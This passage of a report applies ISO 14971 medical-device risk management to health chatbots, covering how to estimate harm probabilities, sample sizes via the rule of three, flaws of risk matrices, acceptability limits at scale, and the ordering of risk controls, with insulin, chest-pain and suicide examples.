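The same risk can look negligible or alarming depending on whether the maker counts it per conversation, per patient or per month. If one in 200,000 insulin conversations causes harm, a patient who asks about her dose every evening for a year has about a one in 550 chance of being harmed, and a service that handles a million such conversations a month would harm about five people a month. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes this ambiguity for AI systems in general, where the chance that one interaction causes harm is usually low but the probability can be high if the event is defined differently. The maker's acceptability criteria have to use the same unit as its estimates.

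Some harms can't sensibly be given a probability per answer. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) argues that harm in therapy builds up over many turns, as a chatbot dismisses a patient's feelings or reinforces negative thoughts, and rarely comes from one overtly toxic response. The probability of that harm has to be estimated over a course of conversations with one patient. A single answer is a reasonable unit when the information in it could be dangerous. A researcher interviewed in Harvard's *how close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling* (2025) describes a list of 30 questions about suicide, graded by the risk that an answer could lead to self-harm. Asking which US state has the highest suicide rate is among the lowest-risk questions, since nobody can use the answer to hurt themselves.

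### A chatbot and a possibly suicidal user

*Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework for assessing the novel scope* (November 2025) is the most direct attempt to quantify P1 and P2. It uses the example of a chatbot talking with a user who may be suicidal.

The researchers tested whether 14 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families could recognise suicidal thoughts, requests for therapy, and conversations that had come to resemble therapy. The models had between 270 million and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that roughly indicate a model's size. Larger models generally performed better, with some notable exceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the test material and psychiatrists checked it. Gemini did well on neutral content but often made mistakes when writing suicidal or therapy-like exchanges, the cases that matter most here.

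From each model's false-negative rate (the share of cases it missed), the researchers estimated P1 and P2.

| | Definition in the study | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | Likelihood that a hazard progresses to a hazardous situation | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| P2 | Likelihood that the hazardous situation results in harm | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.6 × 10⁻³ |

Multiplying the highest P1 by the highest P2 gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 25 harms in 10 million exposures. This is an upper bound for the group of 14 models and may not describe any one of them, because the highest P1 and the highest P2 may come from different models. Likewise, the product of the lowest values, about 1.4 × 10⁻¹², is a lower bound that may not describe any single model.

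The study defines P1 as starting from a hazard that is already present, so an "exposure" here is an occasion when the hazard is present, not a conversation. To get a figure per conversation, a maker must also multiply by the share of conversations in which the hazard arises. If it arose in one conversation in 1,000, the ceiling would fall to 2.5 in a billion conversations.

P2 also has an unusual meaning in this study. In the insulin example it depends on the woman, but here the models' missed detections are used to estimate P2 as well as P1. No patients took part, so the data don't show how often a suicidal person acts on what a chatbot writes, and any estimate of how often a missed detection leads to a death has to rest on an assumption. The researchers present the method as a way to make assumptions explicit and to find where real-world evidence is needed, and it works well for that purpose.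 But the numbers are a poor basis for approving a chatbot, and most patients now use much larger models than the ones studied.

A maker also can't replace these estimates with a published rate of unsafe answers. The dental implant paper cites research in which roughly 5% to 13% of popular chatbots' replies to patients were potentially unsafe or harmful. Those percentages are hundreds of times the paper's highest P1, but they measure how often a hazard appears in an answer, before any filter has acted or any patient has read it.

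When the FDA's outside advisers discussed a hypothetical therapy chatbot for adults with major depression in November 2025, they asked for studies that quantify the risk of suicide or other harm, Law360 reports. They also wanted a control group in the studies of whether the product relieves symptoms. A control group would help with the baseline problem too, if the study were large enough to detect events as rare as suicide.

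### The rule of three

A short derivation shows how large a study has to be. Suppose that a chatbot fails in a fraction p of conversations and that each conversation is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

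If 300 conversations produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 100. Likewise, a trial with 300 patients and no suicides could not rule out a suicide rate of 1%. Showing that failures occur in fewer than one conversation in a million takes about three million conversations without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is one failure.

Those three million conversations must all be ones in which the hazard could arise, so chats about hay fever don't count as evidence about insulin. Someone also has to check each conversation for failures, and no maker can have clinicians read them all. When Lim and colleagues tested judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 16% of safe dialogues as unsafe. At that rate it would raise about 480,000 false alarms in three million conversations, and people would have to review every one before the maker could conclude that no failures had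 occurred. A judge with fewer false alarms may miss more failures. If it catches only 80% of them, the maker needs 3.75 million conversations for the same assurance.

Splitting the probability can reduce the testing needed. If the limit is one harm in a million insulin conversations and P2 is 1 in 40, then P1 only has to be below 1 in 25,000, which takes 75,000 clean conversations to show. But the reduction depends entirely on P2, the number the maker knows least about. If P2 is really 1 in 4, the same test allows ten times as much harm.

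The 3/n limit is deliberately pessimistic. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that someone who wants to avoid needless regulation could use the lower confidence limit instead. But the lower limit is zero after any run with no observed harm, even a very short one, so a maker could claim that a chatbot is harmless after testing it once. Only the upper limit makes sense for the version gate.

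The rule also shows how much the suicide study depends on calculation. Direct evidence for its lowest P1, 2.0 × 10⁻⁸, would require about 150 million cases without a failure. The psychiatrists can't have checked that many, so the figure must come from combining other estimates, and multiplying them could again understate the risk. If three detectors each miss one case in 100 and their errors are unrelated, all three will miss the same case one time in a million. But that rate could be as high as one in 100 if the same veiled phrasing defeats all three.

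### Why test prompts are a poor sample

Test conversations break both conditions behind the rule of three. They are rarely independent, because testers tend to write one scenario and then vary it. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai did this when they tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health in early 2026. They wrote cases in 21 specialties and ran each in 16 variations, changing details such as the patient's race and gender, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*. The product triggered suicide-crisis alerts inconsistently, even when users described specific plans for self-harm.

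Variations like these help find inconsistency, but 16 versions of one case do not count as 16 independent trials. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 16 versions and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 8.5, so each case is worth about two independent trials. Three million such conversations without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 118,000. A run with no failures also cannot be used to estimate ρ, because there are no failures to correlate. Repeating an identical prompt adds even less information, because a language model's errors are mostly systematic.

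Test prompts also differ from what real patients type, and a patient's writing style alone can change a model's output, as Shawon and colleagues note. A test in fluent, well-organised English would therefore underestimate P1 for many of the people who most need help.

The length of the conversation also matters. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not, at different points in eight therapy transcripts, five real and three synthetic. They then had 49 models and eight clinicians tell the two kinds apart. The models' F1 scores fell as the conversation before the statement grew longer, while the clinicians' mean was 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. Even so, eight of the nine proprietary models scored higher than the clinicians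 at 200 turns. The content of the conversation also affected the models' scores, and adversarial content caused the largest drop.

Restating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the loss in therapy conversations, but only 38% in adversarial ones. A maker's estimate from single prompts therefore does not apply to the two-hundredth turn of a conversation.

Testing can also overestimate how often harm will occur. A suicide test consists largely of users in danger, who make up a small share of real traffic. If a model misses 1 in 100 of these users and they account for 1 in 1,000 conversations, the miss rate across all conversations is 1 in 100,000. The maker needs data on real use to make that conversion, and may have none before release.

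### When nobody can estimate the probability

ISO anticipates this problem in its 2020 guidance. Makers can often estimate a numerical probability for random faults, such as a worn part. ISO considers the frequency of systematic faults difficult to estimate accurately, because measuring it takes extensive data and experts have not agreed on a method. It advises makers to concentrate on preventing such faults instead of estimating their risk. A maker that can't estimate the probability of harm may base its acceptability criteria on severity alone.

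*A New Methodology for Information Security Risk Assessment for Medical Devices* (2020) describes a 2017 scoring system for medical device security that set the likelihood of every attack at 1. The system's developers cited FDA guidance on using a worst-case estimate when adequate probability data are lacking. The 2020 paper considers the lack of a likelihood estimate a weakness.

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, has a related convention for choosing a software safety class. The maker assumes that the software will fail, setting the probability of failure to 1, and then considers what harm could follow, taking into account only controls outside the software. Software is in class A if it cannot contribute to a hazardous situation or if the remaining risk is acceptable. It is in class B if it could contribute to an unacceptable risk of non-serious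 injury, and in class C if that injury could be serious or fatal.

A chatbot that gives insulin doses would normally be in class C. A nurse who checks every dose could lower the class, but a filter inside the same software system could not. The class determines how thoroughly the maker must design, test and document the software. The convention does not forbid any software, and many life-saving devices run on class C software. Class C requires a detailed design, but this has limited value for a language model, because even a very detailed description of the code around the model would not explain why it gave a dose of twelve units instead of four.

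Using the worst possible severity to decide which answers patients may see is much more drastic. An answer to almost any health question could lead to a death in some circumstances, as these invented examples show.

| Question | Ordinary advice | Worst case after the advice | Worst case after a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I have a headache | Rest, drink water, take a painkiller | It is a bleed in the brain, and the patient stays at home | The same patient never learns which headaches need an ambulance |
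| What can I take for a cold? | Paracetamol, within the limit on the packet | The patient also takes a cold remedy containing paracetamol, and the liver fails | The patient takes both anyway, without hearing of the limit |
| My calf hurts after a run | Rest it for a few days | A clot in the leg travels to the lungs | The patient gets no warning about clots |
| I have heartburn | Try an antacid | It is a heart attack | The patient goes to bed without knowing the warning signs |

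Every cell in the last two columns has the highest severity. If the maker ignores probability, it has to block all four answers, including the advice about paracetamol, which is correct and helps nearly everyone who follows it. Blocking them doesn't lower the severity, because the refusals are rated equally severe. Only probability distinguishes a good answer from a reckless one here, so a maker that ignores it has no reason to prefer either answering or refusing.

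A more workable approach is to assume the worst only for the event that nobody can estimate. In the insulin chain, the maker could suppose that the model always drafts a wrong dose and keep the other figures. That gives 1 × 1/10 × 1/40, or one harm in 400 conversations, which is 500 times the original estimate and more than any sensible maker would accept. But even a small test can lower it. If 300 independent insulin conversations produce no wrong drafts, the maker can use the rule of three to replace the 1 with 1/100, and the estimate becomes one in 40,000. A maker that can defend such an upper limit has a probability to work with, and so has little reason to judge by severity alone.

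### Answer ratings that leave out likelihood

Many published schemes for rating chatbot answers do not estimate the probability of harm. In *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation*, Tamayo, Nishiyama and colleagues (2026) use several language models in sequence. One makes a first assessment, three specialised agents review it for medical, ethical and legal risk, and another settles disagreements. They tested the system on 126 pairs of patient questions and chatbot answers from a Japanese dataset. The version that could look up outside documents got all three labels right for 76 pairs (60.3%), compared with 62.7% for repeated assessment without the look-up.

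Each label is either true or false, and medical risk is "true" if an answer contains inaccurate medical information. In one example, a chatbot recommended regular exercise to a very breathless patient with chronic lung disease, and the expert objected that such patients should not force themselves to make movements that cause breathlessness. An answer recommending a tenfold insulin overdose would get the same label. In ISO 14971 terms, the system detects hazards but does not estimate the severity or probability of harm.

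Doshi's scheme grades severity by using three judge models to check each answer for six kinds of wording: treatment instructions, warnings against combining drugs, doses, advice on urgency, mentions of high-risk medicines, and overconfident claims. The models score each kind by how serious the result would be if the patient acted on it, and the highest score is the answer's overall score.

Doshi applied this to six small models, three general and three medical, using 200 real patient questions. The models' average scores ranged from 1.24 to 1.43 out of 5. Two of the medical models mentioned high-risk medicines less than their general counterparts but made more serious overconfident claims. The judges agreed fairly well on four of the categories, with a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect) of 0.53 to 0.71. On high-risk medicines and overconfident claims, which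 need more clinical judgment, alpha was only 0.19 and 0.31.

The low averages are consistent with the argument that severity alone would block most answers, because the judges scored the likely meaning of the wording and not the worst thing that could follow from it. A saline rinse scores 1 because hardly anyone comes to serious harm from one, so the score already includes a judgment about probability. The treatment of hedging shows this more clearly. Doshi's rules give some hedged statements a lower severity and do not count a claim as overconfident if a word such as "might" appears nearby. But a stroke is equally severe whether the chatbot was confident or hesitant. Confidence belongs in P2 because it changes how likely the patient is to act.

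The scheme also ignores whether an answer is correct, so good advice can get a high risk score. Telling a woman with dangerously low blood sugar not to inject her insulin may save her life, but it is close to the example that scores 5. Across 300 answers, Doshi found almost no correlation between the risk score and a measure of factual error (−0.065), and concluded that tests of factual accuracy overlook a separate kind of danger. That conclusion may well be true, but the low correlation is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because a score that rises for both correct and incorrect instructions is likely to track errors poorly.

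Leaving out likelihood also distorts comparisons between hazards. Suppose one piece of advice gives 1 reader in 50 a day of vomiting, while another kills 1 in 50 million. Among a million readers of each, the first makes 20,000 people ill and the second will probably kill nobody. A scheme based only on severity ranks the second as far worse, so the maker would focus on it.

Such a scheme cannot account for most safeguards either. If a notice persuaded half of all patients to phone a nurse before injecting, and the nurses caught every wrong dose, the risk from a wrong dose would halve. The answer would still score 5.

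## Setting the threshold for acceptable risk

After estimating a severity and a probability for each row of the hazard list, the maker must decide which risks are low enough to accept. ISO 14971 sets no limit, so the maker applies its own criteria, derived from top management's policy.

The policy for acceptable risk is easy to confuse with the criterion for meeting it. For a chatbot that discusses insulin, the policy might be that patients must face no greater risk than they would with the best advice available elsewhere. The criterion might be severe low blood sugar in fewer than one in a million insulin conversations. *ISO TR 24971:2020* (Bills, 2020) says the policy must take into account the regulations where the product is sold, international standards, the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the known concerns of stakeholders. Bills, a long-standing member of the ISO group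 behind the standard, also warns against using one risk chart for every device a company makes. Using a single chart for a general chatbot would be the same mistake, because the chatbot performs the functions of many devices.

The criteria for acceptable risk have to change as the state of the art changes. According to BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019), a product may fall short of the state of the art if it is more hazardous than the available alternatives without offering more benefit. Those alternatives include doing nothing. An implant maker might revisit this comparison every few years, but a chatbot's competitors release new models every few months, so an error rate that was tolerable at launch could be hard to defend a year later.

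### Three requests on a matrix

Many makers express their criteria as a risk matrix, with severity on one axis and probability on the other. The matrix below contains three requests to a chatbot: which cream to use for poison ivy, whether chest pain needs a hospital, and how to adjust an insulin dose. The probabilities are invented and are expressed as harms per conversation on each topic.

| Severity | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Over 1 in 10,000 |
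| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | Acceptable | Look for more controls | Unacceptable: **chest pain** |
| Serious injury | Acceptable | Look for more controls: **insulin** | Look for more controls |
| Minor injury | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable: **poison ivy cream** |

The cream irritates the skin of one user in 1,000, which is common but minor. The insulin risk is one in 200,000, from the earlier example. For chest pain, suppose that one in 20 people who ask is having a heart attack, the chatbot wrongly reassures one in 20 of those patients, and one in 10 of the patients it wrongly reassures dies as a result. That makes one death in every 4,000 conversations about chest pain.

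Companies often label the middle region of a risk chart "as low as reasonably practicable". Bills considers this an error because the phrase describes an approach to reducing risk, not an area on the chart. The maker should look for further controls for any risk in that region.

### What is wrong with matrices

The best-known critique, risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Very different risks can share a cell. In the matrix above, an insulin risk of 1 in 900,000 gets the same rating as one of 1 in 11,000, which is about 80 times as large.

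A matrix can also rank a larger risk below a smaller one. The cream could irritate half its users and its risk would still be acceptable, while one faint in 900,000 insulin conversations obliges the maker to look for more controls. Over 900,000 conversations of each kind, 450,000 irritated rashes would therefore rank below one faint. Someone might defend that ranking, but it is hard to see from the matrix that a choice was made.

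Cox found that when severe harms are rare and mild ones common, a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than ranking the risks at random. Much health advice fits that description. The ratings are also subjective, so two people can rate the same risk in opposite ways.

Better colouring solves only part of the problem. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why a matrix also needs an intermediate category between acceptable and unacceptable. If risk is probability times severity, points of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve. If an unacceptable cell shared an edge with an acceptable one, the curve through the middle of that edge would cut both cells, so some points in the acceptable cell would be riskier than some in the unacceptable cell.

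The column for the lowest probability category extends down to zero, so even in the row for death it includes points with almost no risk, and none of its cells can be unacceptable. Cox showed that, under two further consistency conditions, a three-by-three matrix with three categories has only one possible pattern, the one above. This pattern is necessary but doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, as the rashes show. It also makes a death rate just under one in a million acceptable, however many people use the product.

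Some makers replace the cells with scores and multiply them. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) does this for security threats to a healthcare system built on a language model, scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 each. An almost certain event with no clinical harm scores 5 × 1, and a rare life-threatening one scores 1 × 5, so both get 5. The scores only rank the levels, but multiplying them treats a life-threatening event as exactly five times as bad as a harmless one. The product is therefore a poor basis for deciding what to accept, and Bills rejects the similar risk priority number from FMEA for that purpose. It may be adequate for a rough ordering of threats, which is how Nagaraja and Bahsi use it.

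Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends matrices, arguing that they prompt useful discussion, bring some consistency and direct decision-makers to the highest priorities. Talbot also points out that Cox advised caution and careful explanation of the judgments inside a matrix, not abandoning matrices. Bills's distinction supports this defence, because if a matrix only helps people apply a policy, they can overrule it when its result is absurd. The defence is weaker at the version gate, where the line between two cells may determine whether a product goes into service. A maker with numerical estimates can compare them directly with a numerical limit, and then the matrix adds little.

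### How severity changes the acceptable error rate

A single limit on errors also fails when a product can be wrong in two directions. A chatbot that screens for heart attacks can miss one, or it can send a healthy person to hospital. Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, combine the two errors in one measure:

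expected risk = (false-alarm rate) + c × (miss rate)

Here c is the harm from a miss divided by the harm from a false alarm, multiplied by the ratio of people who have the condition to people who don't. If one in 20 people who report chest pain is having a heart attack, and the maker considers a missed attack 190 times as harmful as a needless trip to hospital, c is 190 × 1/19, or 10.

Haimerl and Reich used artificial error curves instead of training a classifier. In these curves, lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms. For one curve, the best threshold changes when c rises from 1 to 10.

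| Threshold chosen for | Misses | False alarms | Expected risk if c is really 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c = 1 | 22% | 22% | 2.39 |
| c = 10 | 1.4% | 78% | 0.92 |

The first threshold looks balanced but carries more than twice the risk. Haimerl and Reich found that, across their curves, a tenfold change in this ratio could raise the overall risk by up to 196%, so the wrong threshold can nearly triple it. They also reviewed 30 recent papers on medical classifiers and found that most did not weigh errors by their consequences.

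The same formula shows why a maker can't reuse a threshold in a different setting. If only one in 1,000 chatbot users who mention chest discomfort is having a heart attack, and a missed attack still counts as 190 times as bad as a needless trip, c falls to about 0.19. The best threshold then allows far more misses. A maker that finds this intolerable has to give missed attacks a much higher weight or build a better classifier.

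The error curves are invented, so the percentages don't describe any real product. The calculation also assumes that correct answers do no harm, and it covers only yes-or-no classification, so it suits an emergency filter better than a conversation. But it requires the maker to state how many needless hospital trips it would accept to avoid one missed heart attack, which a matrix with a single row for "chest pain" leaves out.

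### One harm in a million

Suppose a manufacturer accepts one serious harm per million uses. A device that clinics use 10,000 times a year would meet that criterion while causing one serious harm a century, whereas a chatbot with 10 million health conversations a day would meet it while causing ten a day.

| | Device | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses per year | 10,000 | 3.65 billion |
| Serious harms at one per million uses | 1 in 100 years | 10 a day |
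| Limit per use that would allow one serious harm a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3.65 billion |
| Serious harms avoided per year by halving the risk | 0.005 | 1,825 |

Ten million a day is a modest figure, since OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) puts the number of people who ask ChatGPT about healthcare at more than 40 million a day. By June 2026, more than 230 million people a week were asking it about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Some of those questions are about insurance or preparing for appointments, where an answer rarely injures anyone, so the number of conversations that could cause serious harm is smaller.

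One response is to tighten the limit per use until the total looks tolerable. Limiting the chatbot to one serious harm a year would require a rate below one in 3.65 billion conversations. By the rule of three, a maker would need about 11 billion conversations without a serious harm to demonstrate that rate. That is three years of the chatbot's traffic, so no maker could do it before release.

A limit per person protects heavy users better than a limit per conversation. If nobody may face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm in a year, a person with diabetes who asks one question a day needs a chatbot that causes serious harm in at most one in 36.5 million conversations. For someone who asks once a year, a rate of one in 100,000 is enough. But a limit per person does not cap the total either, since across 230 million people it would still allow up to 2,300 serious harms a year.

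A limit on the total number of harms has the opposite weakness. If each product is allowed one serious harm a day, ten companies that split the traffic are allowed ten, while one company with all the traffic has to be ten times as safe per conversation. Patients are no better off when the traffic is split. A company could also meet its limit by turning people away, and some of them would then get worse advice elsewhere or none. Benefits also grow with use, and a chatbot that causes ten serious harms a day might prevent many more.

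ISO 14971 allows a maker to apply a per-person limit to each risk and to use the total expected harm across all users in its separate criteria for overall residual risk. The total probably works best as a trigger for action. If expected harms exceeded an agreed number a year, the maker would have to keep looking for controls and senior managers would have to review the decision. A fixed ceiling on the total would mostly penalise products for having many users.

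### Acceptable, or as low as possible

The difference in scale matters most when a risk already meets the acceptability criteria. ISO 14971 then does not require the manufacturer to reduce the risk further, even if a cheap control would do so, or to carry out a separate benefit-risk analysis for it.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter, according to *Risk Management for MDR* by the device consultancy NAMSA. NAMSA reads it as requiring makers to reduce every risk, even a negligible one, as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and then to weigh each remaining risk against the benefit. The bodies that audit device makers in Europe often complain that makers have not reduced risks far enough, or have used acceptability criteria as a reason not to consider more controls.

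This conflicts with van Vroonhoven's view that the regulation and the standard do not differ in content. BSI, one of the auditing bodies, takes a position in between. It treats the EU rule as an input to top management's policy, so a maker selling in Europe can write "as far as possible" into that policy and then follow the standard. The maker adds controls until another one would either reduce risk no further or harm the benefit-risk balance. BSI also rejects cost as a reason to accept an unnecessary risk. Its reading seems workable because the standard lists "as far as possible" among the approaches a policy can adopt. A maker that chooses a different approach and relies on the standard alone would still fall short of the EU rule.

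Suppose a new filter costs $10 million a year and would halve the risk for either product in the table. It would prevent 1,825 serious harms a year from the chatbot, at about $5,500 each, and one every 200 years from the device, at a cost of $2 billion. If both products already meet a limit of one in a million, ISO 14971 requires neither maker to buy the filter. NAMSA reads the EU rule as requiring both to buy it. A policy of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable would require only the chatbot's maker to buy it, which seems the most sensible result, but NAMSA says that policy isn't acceptable in Europe.

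Bills considers it difficult, if not impossible, to prove that risk can't be reduced further, because a maker could always add one more control with some tiny effect. A chatbot's maker, for example, could always have it refuse another topic. In practice, the condition about benefit sets the limit, since each refusal also withholds advice that would have helped someone. In the heart attack example, the maker reduced misses from 22% to 1.4% by accepting false alarms for 78% of healthy people. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how heavily the maker weighted misses and false alarms.

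### FDA's grid

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper sorts generative AI functions on a grid with different axes. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the activity axis has four levels:

- information that doesn't direct the user, such as a score for heart disease risk
- information that directs an action, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care
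- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action

The other axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on an incorrect output. FDA places advice on hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy low on the grid. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, ranks high, although in both cases the software only provides information.

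FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. The law firm Hall Render explains in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) that an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less directive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a tool that begins with general information and gradually becomes more directive over a conversation. A chatbot might explain how insulin works in its first answer and suggest a dose in its tenth, so a maker that rates only the opening answers would underestimate how directive the chatbot can be.

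Lenz thinks the grid mirrors ISO 14971, with the consequences axis standing in for severity and the activity axis for probability. As software becomes more autonomous, people oversee it less, so an incorrect output is more likely to cause harm.

The parallel is only partial because Lenz's argument concerns what happens after an error. It therefore applies mainly to P2, the chance that a hazardous situation leads to harm. A system's autonomy alone does not determine how often it makes errors. Two chatbots that both suggest insulin doses belong at the same point on the grid, even if one is wrong once in 100 answers and the other once in a million. An autonomous system that almost never fails could be safer than an unreliable one that only provides information.

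The consequences axis does not match severity exactly either. FDA is considering whether functions for patients should rank higher on it, because patients are less able to check an answer. A patient's inability to spot a wrong dose makes harm more likely, but it does not make the injury from a given overdose worse.

The grid is therefore unsuitable for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It makes more sense as a guide to how much evidence a maker should provide, which is one of the uses FDA suggests. Covington notes that even for this use, FDA has not described how much scrutiny each region would bring or how the regions relate to the three existing device risk classes.

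The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers and AI developers among other businesses, supports the two axes but wants clearer rules for placing a product on them. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it warns that sharp boundaries could lead companies to design products with the categories in mind instead of the risks. The Chamber's members would benefit from lighter rules, but the warning applies to any matrix. The Chamber also objects to treating patient-facing tools as riskier by default, since preparing someone for a future appointment is very different from recommending an immediate change of medication. This is a fair objection to a blanket rule, but the insulin example clearly belongs to the second kind.

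### As good as which clinician?

FDA also discusses comparing the software with clinicians. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two possible comparators: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice". FDA leaves open whether these clinicians should be generalists or specialists. If a clinician will use the software, the comparator might instead be the clinician and software working together.

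The expert panel is probably a stricter standard than the typical doctor, because several experts in discussion can correct errors that a doctor would make alone. Under either standard, the maker would have to show that its chatbot does at least as well as the clinicians on the same cases. This would set a threshold without anyone having to decide in the abstract how many injuries are acceptable.

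However, an average score can hide the most serious errors. A chatbot that answered routine questions better than the median clinician could match that clinician overall even if it missed more heart attacks. The criteria would need separate limits for the most severe harms, which are rare enough that comparing a chatbot with clinicians could require a very large study. A model can also give the same wrong answer to everyone who describes a symptom in a particular way, whereas errors vary between clinicians.

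For many patients, the median clinician is also the wrong comparison. The woman who finds her blood sugar high before dinner may have no doctor to ask. A chatbot slightly worse than the median clinician might still reduce her risk if she would otherwise guess, but it might increase her risk if she would otherwise phone a diabetes nurse. BSI's account of the state of the art allows for both comparisons, since it includes other treatments as well as no treatment. A maker would need to know what its users would do without the chatbot, and for a general-purpose model this varies between users.

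Lenz points out that acceptance criteria should follow from the requirements a maker sets when it designs the product, but FDA does not discuss how to write such requirements for software with open-ended outputs. Lenz thinks that question should arguably come before any discussion of how to assess the risk.

### Who would write the policy

A company that sells a diabetes adviser built on someone else's model is the manufacturer, so its top management writes the policy on acceptable risk. The model's developer might set its own limits, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether they are strict enough for people who inject insulin.

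Nobody has that duty under ISO 14971 for a general-purpose chatbot with no declared medical purpose. If the developer follows the standard voluntarily, its top management writes the policy. Without device regulations to follow, the managers would have to rely mainly on the state of the art, which the developer and its competitors largely define, and on stakeholders' concerns. Bills suggests collecting those concerns through focus groups and from experts in current medical practice. That is manageable for a glucose meter but much harder for a product that 230 million people a week use for health questions, since most of them don't know that anyone is setting a limit.

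The managers would also be deciding how many serious injuries to accept from a product whose revenue grows with use. Device makers face the same conflict of interest, but a regulator or an auditor can challenge their criteria. A developer outside device law could create some of the same pressure by taking two steps that ISO 14971 does not require: publishing its policy, including the expected number of serious harms a year, and giving people outside the company the power to reject it.

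## Choosing controls in order, from design to safeguards to warnings

When a risk does not meet the maker's criteria, ISO 14971 requires the maker to consider reducing it first through inherently safe design, then through protective measures, and then through information for safety. For electric shock, BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* gives the examples of putting live parts where nobody can touch them, adding a cover, and warning of high voltage.

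The order reflects how much has to go right for each control to work. A live electrical part that nobody can reach is safe even for a user who is tired, rushed or unable to read. A cover protects people only while it is in place. A warning works only if the user sees, understands, remembers and obeys it. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the warning works about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

BSI requires controls at the first level, design, to make the hazardous situation impossible. A protective measure only has to make the hazardous situation or the harm less likely, or the harm less severe. BSI counts alarms as protective measures, even though someone has to respond to them.

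### Sorting the controls on a language model

The table applies this test to the usual controls on a chatbot that people with diabetes might use.

| Control | Example | Level | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing a function | The patient chooses from fixed topics, none of which involves doses | Design | She looks for a dose elsewhere |
| Confining the task | The software asks set questions and sends the answers to a nurse | Design | She mentions something the questions don't cover |
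| Fixed emergency text | Clinicians write the advice on low blood sugar in advance | Design, for the wording only | The software does not recognise the emergency |
| Deterministic rule | A formula calculates the dose | Design, for the calculation only | A wrong number goes into the formula |
| Safety training | The developer trains the model not to suggest doses | Disputed | Unusual wording produces a dose anyway |
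| Input and output filters | A second program blocks drafts that contain doses | Protective | It misses a dose or blocks good advice |
| Human review | A nurse reads each draft | Protective | The nurse overlooks an error |
| Hand-over | The chatbot transfers the patient to a clinician | Protective | Nobody is available |
| Disclaimer | "Check this dose with your doctor" | Information | She ignores it |

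The first two rows count as design only if the software enforces the limit. A model prompted not to discuss doses can still discuss them, so the prompt is a protective measure at best.

Fixed text removes the risk that the model words the emergency advice badly, but the software still has to detect when to show it. Doshi cites a study in which symptom-checker apps missed more than 40% of emergencies. A maker could avoid the need for detection by showing the text on every screen, but it would then be a general warning, which patients can easily ignore.

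### UpDoc's dosing rule

A maker can keep a conversation with the patient but take the dosing decision out of it, as in UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025 (K253281) after finding it substantially equivalent to an older insulin dose calculator (FDA, 2025).

The app requires a prescription. A clinician enters a plan that sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient reports her readings, meals, symptoms and injections by keypad, chat or voice, and the software calculates the next dose from the plan. Unless the clinician sets a different limit, one adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%. If she reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells her to seek medical attention.

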